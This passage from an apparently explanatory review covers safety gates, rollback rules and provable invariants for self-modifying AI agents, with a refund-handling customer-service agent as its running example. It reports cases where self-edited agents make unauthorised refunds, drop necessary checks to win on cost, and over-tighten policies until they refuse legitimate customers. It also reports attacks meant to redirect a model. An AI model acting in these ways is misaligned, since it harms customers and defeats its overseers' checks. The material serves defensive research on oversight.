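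Further editing can also bring a failure back. In one history, the selected program was correct at round 20, unsafe at round 63, correct at round 68 and unsafe again at round 93. A different program was selected each time, so the failure returned because of a new mistake, not an outdated score. The company would therefore have to check each new version, add newly discovered cases to its tests and retest its saved versions.

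Zhang and colleagues designed these tasks so that a new rule would break a tempting shortcut. They found no such effect in a more natural setting, where agents revised their own notes and decided how much of a conversation to keep while serving simulated airline and retail customers. In tests where the customer had withdrawn consent, the initial agents proposed an unauthorised change 63 times in 672 trials, and after six generations the agents did so 57 times. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how a selection rule can preserve a failure, but not of how often self-modification causes one.

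### What to run when nothing passes

Most gates keep the incumbent when they reject a candidate. For example, *SEES* (2026), which retrains robot control policies, compares four checkpoints from the retraining with the previous policy and keeps the previous policy if no checkpoint has a higher average success rate. This rule is sensible when the only question is whether the new version is better, but it is unsafe when the incumbent has failed a test that every version must pass, because rejecting the candidates then keeps a known faulty version in service.

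Zhang and colleagues compare this rule with three alternatives.

| Rule when no version passes | What runs next | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The failed incumbent | The known failure continues |
| Restore the first version | The original program | It may break the current rules too |
| Validated rollback | A saved version that passes the current tests, or nothing if none does | The tests may miss a fault |
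| Pause | Nothing, until a version passes | Permitted work stops as well |

To isolate the effect of the rule, they took 42 failed programs and gave two policies the same program, two proposals and test results. The incumbent and both proposals all failed in 6 of the 42 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as editor, and in 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 of these cases, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, while restoring the first version ended the failure.

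A longer follow-up covered 198 histories in which the system always kept the incumbent after a rejection. From the fourth generation on, the full tests identified every unsafe program in use, but the system still ran an unsafe program in 346 later generations, each time because both new proposals had also failed. All but one of the 346 came from histories edited by Qwen3 Coder, and they trace back to only nine starting programs, so the number overstates how widespread the problem was. All 66 histories edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a correct program, but 39 had run an unsafe one at some point, so a company that looked only at the final version would not know that it might have refunds to recover.

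Restoring the first version worked so well partly because the researchers had made sure it was correct. The customer-service company has no such assurance about its original agent, which solved only 60 of the 100 test tasks and may, for example, predate gift cards. A more recent version would usually be better, but the company cannot simply restore the last one that passed.

When the new permission rule took effect in the 72 histories, the researchers took the most recent program in each archive that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rule, 20 of these programs were unsafe, 15 made other errors and 37 were fully correct. Validated rollback avoids running such faulty versions by first testing a saved version against the current rules. The company can make this practical by recording which rules and tests each result refers to, so it knows which versions to retest when a rule changes.

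Sometimes no saved version passes. In another 24 histories, the researchers introduced a rule that every program in the archive broke, including the first. The editor found a correct repair within one generation in 23 histories and within two in the other. In that history, an unsafe program ran for one generation under the keep rule, and nothing ran under the pause rule. The difference was small because repairs came quickly. But if the customer-service agent changed itself once a night, one generation would mean a day of unauthorised refunds under the keep rule, or a day of staff handling refunds themselves under the pause rule. The company could pause only refunds and let the agent continue to answer questions, provided that the fault affects nothing else.

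### Which version to edit next

While a sound version serves customers, the editor still has to write a repair. It can revise the failed version, which contains all the savings made so far, or start again from the first version. Zhang and colleagues compared the two starting points on the same 42 failed programs, with the same tests and feedback. The table shows how many programs were still unsafe after six generations under the keep rule.

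| Editor | Revising the failed version | Revising the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, each on its own failures | 14 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

For the first group of editors, starting from the first version helped in 13 cases and hurt in none, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. Devstral 2 repaired all its programs from either starting point, and the two stronger editors had almost no room to improve. The choice of starting version matters mainly when the editor struggles to find the fault.

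One repair suggests why. A program asked a user for consent, saved the answer and reused it. Before each action it checked the consent's scope, remaining uses and expiry date, but not whether anything had changed since the user agreed. In a test with four requests, the user withdrew consent after the second, and the program carried out all four. The repaired version added the missing check and refused the last two. An editor revising the failed program has to notice that this check is missing, whereas the first version still asks before every action. The repair also raised the cost of the four requests from 16 units to 50, which means that much of the earlier saving had come from skipping a necessary check.

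Starting again from the first version discards useful changes along with the faulty one. Even a version that scores below its parent can be worth keeping, since the best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search descended from such versions. An agent that has improved for a year would lose far more than these small programs do. The company could instead have the editor revise the most recent version that still passes the tests. It could also try both starting points, since neither proposal reaches customers until it has passed.

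The choice of which version to revise also does not protect users during the repair. When the researchers restored the first version after every failed round, the program in use was correct in every generation, whichever version the editor was revising.

### The cost of running only tested versions

If strict checks removed every useful shortcut, the company would have little reason to change the agent. Zhang and colleagues measured which useful shortcuts remain under such checks. Their largest study used 288 starting programs, four kinds of permission task and 12 generations, with the same rules throughout. Under the basic method, the system checked new versions with half of the tests for the first three generations and with all of them afterwards. It kept the current version when no new version passed.

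| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method, revising the current version | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Basic method, revising the first version | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| All tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The two strict methods kept savings of more than 43% and ended with 288 correct programs. The basic method's measured savings were higher, at 60.9%, but part of that came from programs that skip necessary checks or leave permitted work undone.

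Faults appeared early and tended to persist when the editor revised the current version. On the user-consent tasks, which failed most often, 61 to 63 of the 72 histories became unsafe at some point, whichever version the editor revised. At the end, 48 were still unsafe when the editor revised the current version, compared with 7 when it revised the first. Nearly all the changes that introduced a fault also lowered the program's cost, so a gate that selects for lower cost would favor them.

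The average saving of 43% is probably higher than the company should expect. The researchers had added redundant checks to half of the starting programs, and those are easy to remove. In the experiments with OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the median saving was 48% compared with a program with redundant checks, but only 17% compared with one that made a single check per request. The saving also varied widely between tasks. Validated rollback saved 78% on tasks involving login sessions and 22% on those where the program needed a valid approval token to use a tool.

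The figures also exclude the cost of testing. If each accepted version handled only one standard batch of work, testing would cost more than the agent saved. With 100 batches per version, the whole run would save 35% with validated rollback and 37% with full testing from the start, after subtracting the cost of testing. An agent that changes itself every night has only one day of requests in which to recover the cost of each round of tests, so the company could recover that cost by letting the agent change less often.

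## Properties that must hold in every version

Before the customer-service company adopts a new version or restores an old one, it has to know which tests that version must pass regardless of its score. Some of these tests check invariants, such as "the agent never pays a refund without permission". The company cannot inspect every version the agent might produce, but it may not have to do so to establish that an invariant holds.

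### The induction argument

Let A₀ be the first version and Aₙ the version after n accepted changes. Suppose that:

1. A₀ has the property P.
2. Whenever Aₙ has P and the gate accepts a change, Aₙ₊₁ also has P.

Then A₁ has P because A₀ does, A₂ has it because A₁ does, and so on for every later version. This is a proof by induction, so its conclusion is as strong after a thousand changes as after one. If the company instead relies on a separate statistical test for each change, the risk of error grows with every change.

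The company can establish the second condition by checking each candidate, or by restricting the agent's edits so that none of them can break P. A restriction also covers edits that nobody has thought of, but it usually requires a property with more parts. For example, a version that obeys the $500 limit on a single refund could remove the limit in its next change if it had permission to edit the refund code. The company therefore needs a property with three parts: the code enforces the limit, the agent cannot edit the code, and the agent cannot edit the settings that block its access to the code. Changes to the prompt preserve all three parts.

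The property must also hold for the new version as a whole, and checking each change separately may not establish this. One change might let the agent read private notes about customers, and another might let it email outside addresses. Each could be harmless alone, but together they let the agent send the notes to strangers. Pu and colleagues treat such combinations as an open problem, because separately safe changes can conflict through shared memory, permissions or evaluation state. Eisenach and colleagues' harness rules out the conflict in this example by forbidding any process that can read private data from sending it.

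### Where the argument breaks

The argument fails if the gate checks only some of the cases that the property covers. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small simulated world, where an agent must reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Two proposed updates get the agent there with the same score and number of steps, but one makes it displace the sushi. A gate that checks only the score and number of steps must make the same decision about both updates, whatever its threshold.

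To give the gate more to compare, Duan and colleagues' method looks for an alternative to each proposed update that has the same score but visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same state, and a language model judges which is less safe. In tests on six simulated worlds, the share of runs that degraded at some point during ten rounds of self-modification fell from 30.39% to 0.43%. The method helped less with written memories for customer-service agents, where the probability that a harmful update received a higher risk score than a harmless one rose from 0.68 to 0.83. Because the comparison still depends on the replayed cases and a model's judgement, it only partly closes the gap in coverage.

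A test suite can also lose coverage without being changed. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, once an agent revises the procedure it uses to generate changes to itself, tests designed for the old procedure may no longer cover the changes the new one produces.

A second weakness is that the property may describe a model of the agent instead of the agent itself. Eisenach and colleagues proved that a file tool in their harness cannot name a path that leads out of the agent's folders. The theorem covers only the text of the path. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, can sit inside a folder and point outside it, so the harness has to check links separately at run time.

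The company's model could also be wrong about when the agent changes. If it includes only the effects of accepted changes, it leaves out the notes that version B saved while serving customers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* requires safety properties to hold both when an update is accepted and when it is stored and transformed. For example, the agent might save the lesson "refund without a receipt if a manager approves", and a later summary might leave out the manager's approval.

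The argument can also fail when a change in the environment alters what the property requires. When managers gained the right to delegate refunds, the agent that reused a saved permission still met the old requirement but violated the new one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes a similar problem in robots, whose safety constraints may become invalid after a change of platform, controller or surroundings. After such a change, the company needs a version that meets the new requirement before it can restart the induction.

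### What invariants protect and how to check them

A proof covers every case its assumptions describe. An exhaustive check examines every state of a finite model. Testing a sample of cases gives only an estimate for the rest. The same part of an agent often needs more than one of these methods.

| What the invariant protects | What a proof can cover | What an exhaustive check can cover | What the company can only sample |
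|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The code pays no refund without a valid token | The same rule in every state of a small model | Whether the right customers get refunds |
| The evaluator and its records | The agent has no permission to edit the tests or the log | Whether the gate follows its rules for every combination of inputs | Whether the evaluator's verdicts are correct |
| The ability to roll back | A saved file reads back unchanged | An undo in a harness with few possible states | Whether the restored agent behaves as before |
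| Performance on protected tasks | Very little for an agent built on a language model | A fixed list of tasks, if the agent always gives the same answers | Success on other customers' requests |

Limits on an agent's actions are the easiest properties to prove, because ordinary code can enforce them. Eisenach and colleagues wrote their harness in Lean, so their theorems are about checks in the code that runs, and a change that breaks a proved property does not compile. When an agent starts, the harness gives it one token for each thing it may do, such as writing to a certain folder. Every operation on files or the network takes a token as an input, so a tool without the right token has no way to make the request. An agent can give a sub-agent only authority it already has, and it cannot grant itself more.

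Eisenach and colleagues also list the limits of each theorem. The build process is meant to prevent agents from forging tokens, but no theorem proves that it does. The spending theorem shows that an agent and all its sub-agents stay within the first agent's budget, but it covers only one round of budget loans. Proving the same for later loans would require another invariant.

Edit permissions can give the evaluator the protection that statistical gates assume, but they do not make it accurate. For rollback, Sah and colleagues made recovery a condition of acceptance and tested it from a sample of states. The complete agent's performance must be tested repeatedly, because rules that pass individually can still lower performance as they accumulate.

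Lonkar recommends sorting mandatory checks by how the company enforces them. A learned classifier may help decide which cases a person should examine, but it should not be the only safeguard where a violation is unacceptable. To prevent unauthorized refunds, the company should therefore put the rule in the refund code, even if a model also flags suspicious requests.

### Why a neural network's behaviour is usually only sampled

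Suppose the invariant is that the agent never promises an unapproved refund. There are too many possible conversations to check them all. A proof would need a precise definition of a promise and a way to derive the model's replies from billions of weights. No known part of the network contains an explicit rule about refunds that the proof could use.

The company therefore has to read a sample of conversations. If it finds no false promises in 1,000 of them, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is still about 0.3%, which would mean up to three false promises a day at 1,000 conversations a day.

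The induction step is hard to establish too, because retraining can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training data. Pu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which one pass of training on harmless data made GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model more willing to comply with harmful requests. A company that reviewed only the training data would have had little reason to expect this. The company therefore has to test the model again after retraining, and the new test, like the last one, covers only a sample of the model's behaviour.

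Computability theory sets a more general limit. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and concludes that no algorithm can decide, for all self-modifying programs, whether a behavioural property will survive the next change. Properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, remain decidable. The paper also argues that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting safety certificates, unless designers accept restrictions such as a limit on permitted changes. Such a restriction can be mild, since the $500 limit still lets the agent rewrite its whole prompt.

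A company can prove properties of the program around the model. *SEVerA* (2026) attaches a contract to each model call, along with a fallback that a verifier has already checked. For refunds, the contract could require an amount between zero and the price the customer paid. If the model returned anything else, the fallback would refer the case to a person. The requirement then holds for all inputs, while a separate reward measures how well the agent does its work. An amount within the permitted range can still be wrong, and the company would find such errors only by checking a sample of refunds.

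### Release gates and deliberately broken models

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) combines exhaustive checks with sampling in Antahkarana, a program for running agents. He is reporting on his own software and acknowledges that all the figures come from his own tests.

A release gate in this system is a set of automated tests that the developer writes before the feature they cover. Each test checks a claim that a measurement could refute. A new feature must pass its own tests without breaking any earlier ones, so the full set runs on every change. Because the tests come first, the developer cannot fit them to what the feature turns out to do.

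The most important invariant concerns actions. A component called the control ring judges each action that a model proposes. If it allows the action, it issues a token for that action alone, and the code that carries out actions accepts nothing without a valid token. Soni checked three rules:

- no action happens without a matching token from the same time step;
- an agent takes no further action after a supervisor has paused or stopped it;
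- no token works twice.

He wrote a small model of the logic that coordinates these parts. A program begins in the starting state, follows every possible step, and continues until it finds no new states. It found 291, and all three rules held in every one. (One of Soni's tables credits this check with six invariants, but his description covers only these three.)

A checker with a bug that hid every violation would give the same result. Soni therefore also ran the checker on three deliberately broken models, each of which allowed one forbidden step. The checker tries short sequences of steps before long ones, so the first violation it finds is one of the shortest. It found an action without a token after 4 steps, a reused token after 5, and an action after a supervisor's stop after 8. The test suite includes these results and fails if the checker stops finding the faults. The checker might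 still miss a fault that Soni did not think of.

An invariant can also hold for a trivial reason. If a model of the customer-service agent never issued refunds, "no refund without a token" would be true in every state. Soni's model accepted all one million artificial records of legal behaviour that he ran through it, so it does not forbid that kind of ordinary work. It also rejected a record of an action that had bypassed the control ring. Artificial records don't show what the real program does, so he also replays records of actual runs and treats any that the model rejects as a test failure.

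The exhaustive check covers a bounded model of the coordination logic, so it does not prove the result for systems of every size. It also leaves out the learned component that assigns the risk scores the control ring relies on. It can therefore show that every action in the model goes through the ring, but not that the ring allows the right ones. In a separate test, none of the 432 attacks meant to redirect a language model as it drafted actions caused a real action. If those attacks were a random sample, the success rate could still be as high as 0.7%. Real attackers choose their methods, so even that limit may not apply to them.

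A later release added a gate for changes to the system's own abilities. It accepts a change only after a verified gain and a security test, and never because of outdated tests alone. Every change must be reversible in one step. The gate must ignore the model's confidence in its own answers, and the part that proposes changes cannot edit these rules. Soni checked all 72 possible combinations of inputs to the gate, but "verified gain" is itself one of those inputs. The check shows that the gate responds correctly when a gain is marked as verified, but the company would still need a statistical test to find out whether the gain is real.

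In one run with a small language model, this gate accepted a change that raised accuracy on held-out tasks from 20% to 70%. It rejected one that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

Soni reports that the rules on actions held without modification through six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the exhaustive check will give the same answer whatever else the developer adds, as long as the small model of the ring stays the same. Evidence that new features did not open a way around the ring has to come from the replayed records and the other tests.

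### Stricter alone, looser only with a person

Soni's system can also change its own policy, under a rule he calls monotone tightening. It may make the policy stricter by itself, but only a person can make it looser. If Sₙ is the set of actions that the policy allows without restriction after n changes, every change without human approval must satisfy

Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Sₙ

By induction, no series of unattended changes can allow an action that the last approved policy did not.

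Proposed changes are written in a format that can express only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, so they cannot alter the tests or the verifier. A fixed procedure determines whether a change makes the policy stricter, without relying on the proposer's description. In Soni's example, the system used evidence from near misses to lower its notification threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. This made the policy stricter, so the system adopted the change after it passed the tests. The procedure also closes any proposal whose measured effect differs from the predicted one.

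This rule has an obvious weakness, because a policy that forbids everything satisfies it. Suppose each tightening blocks 2% of the legitimate requests the agent still accepts. After 30 changes, the agent would accept only 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% of the legitimate requests it accepted at the start, even though each change looked minor.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes how such a decline could sustain itself. A system with little data about a group sets strict thresholds for it and blocks more of its requests. The system records the blocked requests as anomalies, which appear to justify the strict thresholds. For the customer-service agent, this could happen to customers who write in an uncommon language.

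Marín and Chaudhary still defend a rule that only lets limits tighten, because an attacker could otherwise persuade the system to relax them. They prove that their controller always has a permitted move, but switching the agent off counts as one. They have not yet evaluated their work experimentally. Under this rule, an attacker who faked enough near misses might also get the agent to refuse everybody.

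Experiments suggest that stricter safeguards block more harmless actions in some cases but not in others. Pu and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which stored examples of refusals made a web agent take fewer unsafe actions but also refuse more legitimate requests. In Soni's tests of adjusted thresholds, the system at first missed between 50% and 67% of the cases it should have caught in three collections of held-out records. After the adjustment it missed none and still raised no false alarms. Stricter thresholds can therefore catch more harmful cases without adding false alarms when harmful and harmless cases are easy to separate.

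A stricter policy is not safer when the company has a duty to act. If a customer is legally entitled to a refund, blocking the payment breaks a requirement. The company should therefore pair the rule on tightening with a minimum level of service. Pu and colleagues' ReSI method does something similar for model training. It rules out candidates that comply too poorly with harmless requests compared with the initial model, then chooses the remaining candidate with the largest gain in safety. The company could likewise let the agent tighten its policy only while it still resolves enough legitimate requests compared with a fixed earlier version. A person would decide on any change that fell below this level.

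### Changing a requirement without losing track of what depends on it

Fixed invariants can also block legitimate changes. Suppose the company starts selling furniture and wants to raise the refund limit from $500 to $800. Pu and colleagues distinguish a change that people have authorised from one in which the system redefines success by itself. The company can allow the first kind by letting a named manager change the limit through a route the agent cannot use.

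How much the company has to retest depends on whether it loosens or tightens a rule. Loosening a rule requires approval, but the earlier test results for that rule still count. For example, a version that kept every refund within $500 also kept it within $800. Tightening a rule may not require approval, but it does require new tests. If the company lowered the limit from $500 to $300, it would have to test the current version and any saved version it might restore.

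The higher limit could still undermine other decisions. The company may have decided that refunds did not need a second reviewer because none could exceed $500. To catch such cases, Pu and colleagues propose that each verification record what it relies on, including its access to evidence, the permissions in force and the components involved. A later edit to any of these would trigger a new check. The company's records might look like this:

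| Earlier conclusion | Recorded assumption | Edit that triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|
| No customer receives more than $500 for one order | The agent can pay customers only through the refund tool, once per order | The agent gets a tool that issues store credit |
| Refunds need no second reviewer | No refund exceeds $500 | The manager raises the limit to $800 |
| The agent can reuse a saved permission | Any change in permission also changes the token's version number | Managers gain the right to delegate refunds |
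| The company can restore version A | Version A can read the stored order numbers | A new version changes their format |

Pu and colleagues present this as a direction for research and have not tested it. The harness by Eisenach and colleagues already implements parts of it. When a person approves a build file, which lists commands for the computer to run, the harness stores a hash, a short code calculated from the exact text the person read. Any edit to the file changes the hash and cancels the approval. For its main theorems, the harness also uses a tool that finds the assumptions each proof depends on, so nobody has to remember to list them.

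No comparable tool can derive the assumptions behind a test result. Someone would have had to notice that the saved permission depended on the token's version number and record this before the rules changed. Some assumptions also fail without any edit to the agent, for example when customers start making different kinds of requests, so the company has to repeat important checks on a schedule as well as after edits. It also has to prevent the agent from changing the record of assumptions, because deleting an entry could prevent the check it would have triggered.
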